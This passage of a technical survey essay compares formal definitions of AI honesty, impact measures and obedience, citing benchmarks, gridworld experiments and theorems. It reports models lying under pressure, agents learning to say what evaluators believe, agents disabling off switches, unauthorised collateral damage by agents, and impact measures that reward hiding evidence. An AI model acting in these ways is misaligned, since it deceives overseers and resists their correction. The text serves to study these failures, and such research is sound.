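The sincere referee isn't deceptive because he believes his own call. The lucky liar leaves the crowd with a true belief about the player, though he may deceive them about what he thinks. None of the three properties in the table follows from the other two, alone or together. Each case is a single statement, but a system that only ever made that statement would show the same for the general definitions.

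### Staying ignorant in order to be honest

Now suppose the sales agent runs one test, gets a pass, and decides not to run any more because a failure might lose it the sale. It is 67% sure that the machine is sound. It tells the buyer that the machine is sound and, by its own standard, believes this. If the machine is faulty, the statement is untruthful but honest. It also isn't deceptive, because the agent believes what it has led the buyer to believe.

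Evans and colleagues worry about a more extreme version, "strategic delusion", in which a system comes to believe a falsehood because stating it is useful. An honesty rule would encourage this, since a system can comply by changing its beliefs instead of its statements. They therefore prefer a truthfulness standard for AI systems. Nobody can avoid every error, so they propose banning "negligent falsehoods", statements that current AI should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

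Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, reply that the problem is an overly simple definition of honesty. On their account, an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in what they are doing together. In conversation, this means following the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle. Under this principle, speakers exchanging information should be as informative as the exchange requires, say only what they believe and have adequate evidence for, and be relevant and clear. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a maxim called Consideration, under which speakers should not say something if they have reason to think that the listener, given the stakes, wouldn't rely on the evidence behind it.

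This definition covers misleading truths. In one example, persecutors who don't recognise St Athanasius ask him where Athanasius is, and he answers, "Not far away." His answer is true and he believes it, but it is dishonest under this definition because it tells them less than the exchange requires. The agent that reported one test out of three is dishonest for the same reason. The agent that stopped after one test fails Consideration if it has reason to think the buyer would want more evidence.

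To illustrate deliberate delusion, they imagine a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat, so that he can pass a flat-earth society's lie detector test. He speaks sincerely, but his words are part of a dishonest plan. An agent that always acted honestly in this fuller sense would never take the pill.

The reply works for agents that plan their own delusion. But Evans and colleagues also describe training that accidentally rewards false beliefs, and developers who deliberately instil them. A system with such beliefs has no dishonest plan. If it has no reason to suspect its evidence is poor, it can follow every maxim and still mislead people. A truthfulness standard would catch its false statements, but would miss true statements that mislead, like Athanasius's.

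The fuller definition is also harder to use in proofs because it comes in degrees and depends on the purpose of a conversation. Anyone proving an implication must first choose a threshold and a purpose. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, because people can rely on a tool but can't trust it in the relevant sense. They conclude that "Scientist AI", a proposed predictor whose designers want it to have no agency, could be neither honest nor dishonest.

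### When one property does imply another

An honest and undeluded system is truthful, because if it states S, it believes S, and if it believes S, then S is true. The proof only requires the beliefs the system states to be accurate, but that is still a strong assumption for a system that talks about everything.

The converse needs a different condition. A truthful, undeluded system is honest if it has an opinion on everything it says. When it states S, S is true, so it can't believe the opposite without being deluded. Since it has an opinion on S, it must believe S. Without this condition, a system with no beliefs that reads aloud from an accurate encyclopedia would be a counterexample.

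Non-deception follows if the listener ends up with all the speaker's relevant information and draws the same conclusions from it, because the listener then believes φ only if the speaker does. This requires full disclosure and a listener who reasons as well as the speaker, which is unlikely if the speaker is a very capable AI.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a theorem that derives accurate beliefs from capability. In almost all environments of a certain kind, the honest policies for answering a question are exactly the truthful ones if:

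- **The agent's observations settle the answer.** Given what it observes, one answer must have probability 1. Even the linesmen who are right 99% of the time fail this condition.
- **The agent is capable enough.** It must perform close to optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that such an agent must have a nearly accurate model of the world. Once the model gives the right answer a probability above ½, the agent's best guess is correct.
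- **The answer doesn't affect the agent's reward by changing the world first.** This excludes an adviser whose reward depends on what people do with its advice.

The theorem also assumes that the agent never misperceives its observations and that it divides the world into the same variables as its developers.

Rewarding correct answers can fail to produce honesty, because the people who judge the answers make mistakes too. The paper proves that if an agent can learn to predict those mistakes, a fully capable agent will say what the evaluator thinks instead of what the agent itself believes. Even perfect feedback during training isn't enough if the evaluator would make mistakes on cases outside the training. For example, an agent trained to spot bugs could learn either to report bugs or to report what a human engineer would call a bug. These policies differ only on code that would fool the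 engineer, so if the training contains no such code, feedback on the agent's answers can't distinguish them.

### What a language model believes

Evans and colleagues expect that a good method for attributing beliefs to an AI system will identify beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether beliefs predict behaviour. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some to ask how likely something was and others to ask for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They fitted a statistical model in which a single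 hidden number, the degree of belief, sets the probability of every response. If a language model acts as though it has beliefs, an observer should be able to infer this number from some of its responses and use it to predict the others.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and they also changed their decisions when Smolin and Wilder reworded the same choice, for instance as a bet instead of a probability threshold. In the best models, the probability a model gave when asked directly had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other responses together. This supports tests that ask a model what it thinks, at least for capable models and questions like these. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the hidden number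 is a belief.

They also asked whether a belief belongs to a model or to one running copy of it. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. For a given case, about half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two copies of one model can disagree, so the same statement may be honest from one copy and dishonest from the other.

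*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer its usual helpful-assistant persona gives consistently, over five samples, when it has no incentive to lie. Anything that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even when the model is playing a character. That makes sense for testing whether a detector can recover a model's knowledge, but by the same standard an actor would be lying whenever his lines contradicted his beliefs. The paper discards questions that the assistant gets wrong, so every lie in its data is also false. A detector could therefore do well on this data by recognising false statements instead of dishonest ones.

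### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test that keeps the two apart. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. One prompt puts the model under pressure to misstate the fact, perhaps by asking it to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. Separate, neutral prompts ask for the fact three times, with two further checks for yes-or-no questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and then:

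- The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth.
- The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief.

The honesty score is one minus the proportion of lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show why a test of accuracy can't replace a test of honesty.

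Newer results vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports honesty scores of about 45% for Code World Model, a coding model, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote. Neither result covers the strongest models of late 2026.

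The benchmark's definition of lying has several gaps. Evasion doesn't count as a lie, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their scenarios and don't check whether the model has it, though they report that when they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. Because they elicit beliefs in separate conversations, a contradiction could mean the model's beliefs changed under pressure. They try to prevent this by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence, but Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a model's own reasoning can also change its beliefs.

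It isn't always clear what a model has asserted. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes an automated judge that sometimes disagreed with a benchmark's labels. In one category, 11 of the judge's 13 false alarms were cases where a user supplied a draft containing a false claim and the model continued it. The judge classified this as asserting the claim, but in the benchmark it was labeled as making no commitment.

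A high honesty score also doesn't show that a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the honesty scores of 12 models with their success as imposters in a game of hidden roles. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but did about as well as the average imposter. The paper presents this comparison only as an exploratory check.

Ren and colleagues also deliberately leave out lies of omission, so the sales agent's "It passed a pressure test" would not count as a lie, although it deceived the buyer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes another benchmark, Liar's Bench, that includes strategic omissions and evasion through irrelevant truths.

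## Definitions of limited impact

An agent could obey every request, never state a falsehood, and still smash a vase because it stood on the shortest path. Designers could penalise smashing vases, but they can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Impact measures offer a general penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for its task, s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the deviation between the two, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

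Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices. This produces a grid like the one for encryption, with baselines in place of attack models and deviation measures in place of goals. They compare three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
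- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

Two of the deviation measures use reachability, R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and the maximum is over policies. With γ = 1 ("undiscounted"), this is the best chance of ever getting from x to y. With γ below 1, slow routes count for less. The three measures are:

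- **Unreachability:** 1 − R(s; s′).
- **Relative reachability:** the average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).
- **Attainable utility:** the average over a set of auxiliary goals i of |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|, where Vᵢ(s) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i from s.

As written, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts gains too. Designers can switch either measure to the other convention, and one of the hard cases below depends on which convention they choose.

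### A room with two vases

Suppose a room contains two vases, A and B. The agent can smash either at any time, and nobody can mend them. The four states differ in which vases are whole. The baseline is the state with both whole, and reachability is undiscounted. The two auxiliary goals are putting flowers in A and putting flowers in B, each worth 1.

| What the agent breaks | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
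|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase A | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Both vases | 1 | ¾ | 1 |

Breaking A reduces the number of states the agent can reach from four to two, and breaking both reduces it to one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built attainable utility preservation (AUP) on the third measure and the stepwise baseline. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for what the agent could achieve on goal i if it took action a first, and ∅ for doing nothing. Then

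R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose the agent earns 1 for crossing the room by a shortcut through vase A and 0.9 for going around the vase. With the paper's default of λ = 0.67, the shortcut scores 1 − 0.67 · ½ = 0.665, which is less than 0.9, so the agent goes around. If the shortcut were the only route, the agent would still take it, because standing still earns 0.

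The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one of their small test worlds, five were enough to prevent the side effect. They suggest this works because most goals depend on the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue some of them tends to stay able to pursue the rest.

### Testing the grid on hard cases

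These measures are numbers, so comparing them as definitions requires a pass-or-fail test. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds and checked whether each penalty led to a particular unwanted behaviour. They tried eight values of the weight β for each penalty and kept the best, so a poor choice of β is unlikely to explain a failure.

One gridworld is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Relative reachability and attainable utility both fail when the baseline is the starting state, because the agent takes the dish away to stop the person from eating it, which would be an irreversible change. Both inaction baselines avoid this failure, since the person eats the dish in the baseline too. Unreachability avoids it even with the starting state as the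 baseline, but only because the agent can't return to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's behavior.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) turned this case into a definition: an auxiliary reward creates an "interference incentive" if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. They proved that their method, which rewards the agent for keeping future tasks achievable, creates no such incentive in deterministic environments, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability. In these environments, no penalty in the grid with the inaction baseline creates an interference incentive either, because an agent that does nothing ends up exactly in the baseline state, so its penalty is 0 and no policy can do better. This argument fails in random environments,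 because two runs can end differently even if the agent does nothing in both.

In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline and a whole vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. The starting-state and stepwise baselines avoid this "offsetting" problem. Undiscounted relative reachability also avoids it with the inaction baseline, provided it counts only losses of reachability. An agent that could still put the vase back hasn't lost access to any state, so its penalty is already 0.

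The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual fix is an "inaction rollout", which compares predictions of what would happen from s and s′ if the agent did nothing further.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives cases that the repair misses. In one, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The rollout adds a penalty for the broken vase when the agent opens the door, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent gets no credit for closing it. The other two baselines avoid this problem because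 the vase is intact in both. In a more alarming case, a car has accelerated towards a red light. Hitting a pedestrian is now the default, and the stepwise penalty may even discourage braking.

These cases distinguish all three baselines. The table covers discounted relative reachability, with rollouts for the stepwise baseline. The first two columns come from the experiments and the last from the door argument.

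| Baseline | Preventing others' changes | Undoing a good result | Delayed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | fails | survives | survives |
| Inaction | survives | fails | survives |
| Stepwise inaction | survives | survives | fails |

Each baseline fails a case that the other two survive, so none of them dominates another.

Tests with unavoidable change show differences between deviation measures rather than baselines. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and a good measure should allow this while still discouraging the agent from setting the kitchen on fire. In the gridworld version, a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing it aside and pushing it into a corner are both irreversible, but only the second leaves the box permanently stuck. Unreachability fails with every baseline because it gives both pushes the maximum penalty, while relative reachability and attainable utility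 pass.

Unreachability is nevertheless the stronger definition in the cryptographers' sense. From s, the agent can go to s′ first and then on to any state x, so R(s; x) ≥ R(s; s′) · R(s′; x). The loss for each x is therefore at most 1 − R(s; s′), so relative reachability never exceeds unreachability for the same baseline state. Any limit on unreachability thus implies the same limit on relative reachability. The converse fails for a candle with 100 possible heights. Burning it down by one height has an unreachability of 1 but a relative reachability of only 1/100. The stronger definition needn't be the more useful one, since unreachability gives the loss of one candle height the same penalty as breaking a hundred vases.

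### Is any cell strongest?

Undiscounted relative reachability, counting only losses and using the inaction baseline, is the one cell that passes all four cases. It does not penalize reversible changes, so an agent could leave every drawer in the house open. It also fails a fifth case, in which an agent will be shut down before it reaches its goal unless it disables its off switch. Disabling the switch preserves options the agent would otherwise lose, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalize this.

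Counting gains as well as losses solves the problem, so AUP uses absolute differences. But with the inaction baseline, counting gains makes the rescued vase a deviation again, and the agent puts it back on the belt. AUP combines absolute differences with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, and it passed all five of the tests that Turner and colleagues ran, including the off switch and the rescued vase. Relative reachability as originally proposed passed three. AUP still fails the door case, so every cell in the grid fails at least one case.

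With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the off switch alone under every penalty, but Turner and colleagues found that the AUP agent disabled it unless λ was above 1. The difference may come from the penalty weights, since Krakovna's group tried values of β up to 300.

Vika suggests keeping the inaction baseline and preventing offsetting through the task reward. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is whole, putting it back on the belt costs more than it saves. The inaction baseline then survives offsetting on the condition that designers can write such a reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections:

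- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished task.
- Some tasks have no state that marks their completion.
- An agent that keeps earning after it finishes has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

They consider offsetting unsolved. The last objection seems the most serious, because it brings back the problem that absolute differences were meant to fix.

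Inaction can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline wouldn't penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Follow the road" would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define it for that task.

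### An agent that is unsure of the state

The formulas so far assume that the agent knows what state it is in. Nayebi replaces the state with a belief, a probability distribution over states. If b is the assistant's belief before it acts and b′ its belief afterwards, his penalty for k auxiliary rewards uᵢ between 0 and 1 is

(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|.

The negative of this number is the low-impact reward in his five-part design. For example, uᵢ could equal 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't.

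Averaging over possible states before comparing them can hide a change. Suppose a lever breaks a working off switch and repairs a broken one. If an assistant is 80% sure the switch works, the probability that it works is 0.8 before the assistant pulls the lever and 0.2 afterwards, so the penalty is 0.6. If the assistant is 50% sure, the probability is 0.5 both times and the penalty is 0, even though the lever is certain to change the switch. Calculating the penalty in each possible state and then averaging would give 1. Nayebi's separate reward for preserving the switch uses the same difference of averages, so it has the same problem. His assistant would still wait for approval before pulling the lever, because deference has the largest weight.

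The belief-based penalty can also be too high. If the assistant learns from the human's reply that the switch probably works, its belief changes and it incurs a penalty, even though the world has not changed.

In Nayebi's one-round game, doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so he uses the current belief as the baseline. This is reasonable if only the assistant can change the world. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, the same baseline would penalize the assistant for the food other people eat, as a starting-state baseline does. Nayebi says current methods for measuring this penalty work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and agents that work for hours with tools will need richer training data.

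### Comparing worlds instead of options

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent can still reach or achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and the future-task method therefore protect the agent's own options, when they should protect the people affected. Turner concedes part of this in a comment on Vika's post, saying that a vase on the other side of the planet will never show up in the agent's calculations.

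An older proposal doesn't depend on the agent's options. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u is its task, R is its impact and μ is a weight. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never switched on. They imagine that the signal to start it passes through a noisy wire with a tiny chance of failure. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it fails. They suggest several ways to define R:

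- **Coarse description.** Choose millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a full list of their values, R is the largest difference, over all such lists, between P(V | X) and P(V | ¬X).
- **Importance.** R is how much learning that the AI switched on would change the expected value of the future, for whichever of many utility functions it affects most.
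- **Undetectability.** The AI has low impact if an ideal observer would need a great deal of data from the future to tell whether it had ever run.

Taken literally, the formula for the coarse description can give a tiny R even when the AI changes everything. Suppose that without the AI there are a million equally likely lists, and that the AI moves the world to a different million, also equally likely. No list's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001. Half the sum of all the differences would be 1, the maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other ways of combining the differences, and this example suggests that the choice of method matters a lot.

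Their baseline is close to inaction from the start, so it handles the sushi case well but should share the offsetting problem. In particular, measuring low impact by undetectability rewards an AI for hiding evidence of what it did.

They also don't want to count chaotic effects as high impact when nobody could have predicted them. For example, an AI might swing a close election by serving a voter apricots instead of biscuits. Comparing probabilities instead of outcomes solves this problem if the AI can't predict such effects either. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a better predictor will foresee more consequences of every action, so the impact penalty may push it towards doing nothing.

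An AI that does nothing trivially satisfies most of these definitions. Armstrong and Levinstein consider lowering μ gradually until the AI does something useful, but they warn that there may be no safe setting between useless and dangerous. As an alternative, they propose exempting one intended effect from the penalty. Suppose an AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks instead if the AI is off. They compare only worlds in which the chosen stock turned out best, which has a probability of 1/1000 when the device picks. The AI can then make its owners rich without penalty, as long as the rest of the world looks as it would after a lucky guess. An AI can also evade an impact penalty through a second agent, which is a problem of composition.

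### Impact measures for language-model agents

Nobody can compute reachability for every state of an email account or a software project. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP but replace the attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. If qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a and a₀ is a cautious default action, the agent chooses the action that maximises

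U(a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

They also adjust λ as the agent works. After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the target rate of harm and η is a step size. Harm above the target therefore makes the agent more cautious. They prove that after T steps the average harm is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The proof assumes that the default is harmless and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from it. If the whole panel gives a harmful action the same score as the default, no weight will stop the agent.

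They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. These are results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
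| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates are close to their targets, although the theorem guarantees little over such a short game. With the paper's step size of 0.1, a starting weight of 0 and a λ̄ of 1, it would allow a violation rate up to 11 percentage points above the target. The method also kept violations near the target on coding tasks where the stronger agent had instructions to misbehave. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average and learns from harm that has already happened.

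*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) changes the baseline from inaction to permission. Its benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks counts "collateral damage" whenever an agent makes a change that the user didn't authorise. Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, 15.2% of runs caused such damage, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the rest. Collateral damage and relative reachability are incomparable, since each counts changes that the other doesn't. Permanently deleting a file at the user's request reduces what is reachable but isn't collateral damage. An unauthorised edit that the agent can undo is collateral damage, but its undiscounted relative reachability is 0.

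Reversibility has also returned as a way to classify agents' tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for at a cost, and those that nobody can repair. It argues that a better model or prompt can't reduce the cost of undoing a given action, so developers have to change the tools. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far an agent can undo a tool call. An action with an exact inverse gets full marks, subject to a weight for the kind of action, and one that someone can only partly compensate for loses marks in proportion to the loss. Every irreversible action scores 0, so this score alone, like unreachability, doesn't distinguish a small irreversible action from a disastrous one.

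## Whether obedience, honesty and low impact imply one another

Obedience, honesty and low impact are defined in different formal models, so to ask whether one implies another, we need a single model that contains a stop request, a report and something the AI could damage. No published theorem seems to relate all three, so we constructed the example below for this comparison.

### One project, six policies

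An AI manages a project for someone who can't judge it. The project is equally likely to be good, worth +1 to the human, or bad, worth −2. Only the AI knows which. Events then run as follows:

1. The AI may spend an emergency reserve. Nobody can undo this. It costs the human 1, and it is the only thing the impact measure counts.
2. The AI tells the human that the project is "good" or "bad", or it switches itself off without a word.
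3. The human says "stop" exactly when told "bad".
4. The AI completes the project or stops, and stopping pays 0.

An honest AI says only what it believes. An obedient AI would stop whenever the human asked, even if the human would never normally ask. A low-impact AI leaves the reserve alone. The last two columns give the average payoff and the condition for shutdown instructability that the policy breaks.

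| Policy | Honest | Obedient | Low-impact | Payoff | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully and obey | yes | yes | yes | ½ | none |
| Always say "good", but obey | no | yes | yes | −½ | vigilance |
| Report truthfully, ignore "stop" | yes | no | yes | −½ | obedience |
| Spend the reserve, report truthfully and obey | yes | yes | no | −½ | caution |
| Switch off in silence | yes | yes | yes | 0 | none |
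| Report the reverse and do the reverse of what the human says | no | no | yes | ½ | obedience |

Each of the three policies with negative payoffs lacks exactly one of the three properties, and each lacks a different one. So no two properties imply the third, and no single property implies another.

Each of these policies also violates a different one of Carey and Everitt's conditions. If the AI always says "good", the human learns nothing and lets through a project worth −½ on average, so the human isn't vigilant. If the AI ignores "stop", obedience fails. If it spends the reserve, even an immediate shutdown leaves the human at −1, so caution fails. In this example, an AI with all three properties is shutdown instructable, so its policy is beneficial.

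An AI can benefit the human without being honest or obedient. The AI that reverses everything always lies and never does as it is told, but its two reversals cancel out, as they did for the manipulate-and-invert chatbot, so the human gets the best possible result. Großmann notes that under recent working definitions from OpenAI and the evaluation group METR, deceptive or unauthorised behaviour counts as misalignment whether or not it does harm. This AI is misaligned by that standard.

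Benefit implies low impact here only because spending the reserve lowers the AI's score so much. If spending it lowered the score by only ¼, the AI that spends it would score ¼ and count as beneficial.

### Honesty and vigilance come apart

Honesty produced vigilance in the example because the AI was always right and had to report before going ahead. Suppose instead that it believes a sensor that is stuck on "good". It makes the same statements as the AI that always says "good" and gets the same payoff of −½, but it is honest. Or suppose the AI may go ahead without reporting. If it does, it tells no lies, but the human never hears "bad" and the payoff is again −½. Both AIs are honest, obedient and low-impact, so the three properties together don't guarantee benefit.

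Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' fuller definition of honesty rules out the silence. It also counts negligent falsehoods as dishonest, because they give listeners a reason to distrust the speaker. This includes falsehoods from an AI that should have checked its sensor, but not from one that had no reason to doubt the sensor.

Vigilance doesn't require honesty either. An AI that calls every project "bad" and obeys the human gets stopped every time. The human never does worse than under shutdown, so vigilance holds, as do obedience and caution. This AI is therefore shutdown instructable even though it lies about every good project.

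*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does argue from honesty to safety, but with conditions. It calls a predictor honest if its answers approximate the probabilities that its data and prior assumptions support, whatever effects those answers will have. The main theorem concerns the training process:

(chance that training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

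R may be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are rare among possible predictors. C may be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training gives dangerous predictors no direct advantage. These arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either number. It also excludes harm from honest mistakes, so it offers no protection against the stuck sensor.

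### Safe because useless

The AI that switches itself off trivially satisfies all three properties, and shutdown instructability too. Humans can also satisfy a definition trivially. Carey and Everitt point out that someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant, however little they know. The Scientist AI, the system that the predictor paper describes, could likewise meet its safety criterion trivially. Its guardrail compares the predicted harm from answering with the harm from abstaining, so a predictor that always abstained would never count as dangerous. The paper argues separately that the predictor will be accurate.

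Cryptographers deal with this problem by requiring correctness. A scheme that encrypts every message as the same string of zeros keeps its messages perfectly secret, but nobody can decrypt them, so it doesn't count as an encryption scheme.

In the project example, a similar requirement would be that good projects go ahead. Of the six policies, only the AI that switches itself off fails this requirement. It is weak, since even the AI that always says "good" passes. But combined with honesty, obedience and low impact, it guarantees a payoff of ½, the highest available. Those three properties alone guarantee only 0.

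The fifth desideratum from 2015, which requires useful work, has the same purpose, as does Hudson's guarantee about performance before the first update request. Both are less neutral than correctness, which requires a decryption algorithm to return the message regardless of its content. The requirement that "good projects go ahead" depends on what the human values, and Hudson's guarantee is relative to the original goal, which may be what needs correcting.

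### Nayebi's five rewards

Nayebi makes the fullest attempt to combine these properties in one agent. His assistant maximises a weighted sum of five rewards. The weights in this table are made up, but they satisfy his conditions:

| Reward | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| α₁: deference | 1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 18 |
| α₂: switch access | minus the change in the estimated chance that the off switch works | 10 |
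| α₃: truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 9 |
| α₄: low impact | minus the belief-based impact penalty | 8 |
| α₅: task | the human's payoff, between −B and B | 1 |

Besides running from largest to smallest, the weights must satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

The proof requires c to be the smallest impact penalty above zero. With B = 1 and c = ½, the three conditions become 18 > 14, 9 > 5 and 8 > 4.

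Theorem 1 states that, in the one-round game, every optimal policy waits for the human, preserves the switch, sends only true messages, has no measured impact and then does as well as it can on the task. The proof takes a policy that breaks one of these rules and repairs it:

1. Suppose the assistant sometimes acts without asking. Making it wait gains 2 · 18 = 36 on deference. The most this could cost is 2 · 9 on truthfulness, 8 on impact and 2 on the task, or 28 in all. The repair gains at least 8.
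2. Suppose it waits but sometimes lies. Replacing a lie with a truth gains 18 and costs at most 8 + 2 = 10, so this also gains at least 8.
3. Suppose it is truthful but sometimes has an impact. Removing the impact gains at least ½ · 8 = 4 and costs at most 2, for a gain of at least 2.

If a repair could improve a policy, the policy wasn't optimal. The first step works no matter how careless the human is, because the assistant gets its reward for waiting whatever the reply. This is an advantage over agents that defer only when they expect to benefit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot that maximises a person's utility, and proves that deferring is never its best choice if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain about what the person wants.

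### When the rewards are only approximately right

A real assistant would have to learn these rewards and would maximise them imperfectly. Theorem 2 allows for this by using the three minimum gains, here 8, 8 and 2:

(chance of failure) ≤ (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2) · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

A failure means that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an impact. ε_model is the largest error in the learned total over all possible courses of events, and ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's average total falls short of the best achievable. If both are 0.004, the chance of failure is at most ¾ · 0.02 = 1.5%. Keeping both that small is demanding, since the total can range from −46 to 28.

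The human's average payoff is then at least −B times this bound on the chance of failure, provided the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless.

Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every case. If a learned total is wrong by 30 in one case in a million and exact in the rest, its mean-squared error is only 0.0009, but that one case might be where the assistant thinks it should act alone.

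The definition of ε_ctrl is also odd, because it measures the shortfall on the true total. If the assistant is close to the best achievable true total, failures must be rare however badly it has learned the rewards, so the proof doesn't need ε_model. It would be more natural to assume that the assistant comes within some ε_plan of maximising the *learned* total. Its shortfall on the true total is then at most ε_plan + 2ε_model, and the theorem still holds, with this expression in the second bracket and a slightly better constant.

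### What the proof takes for granted

Three of the design's definitions do more work than they seem to.

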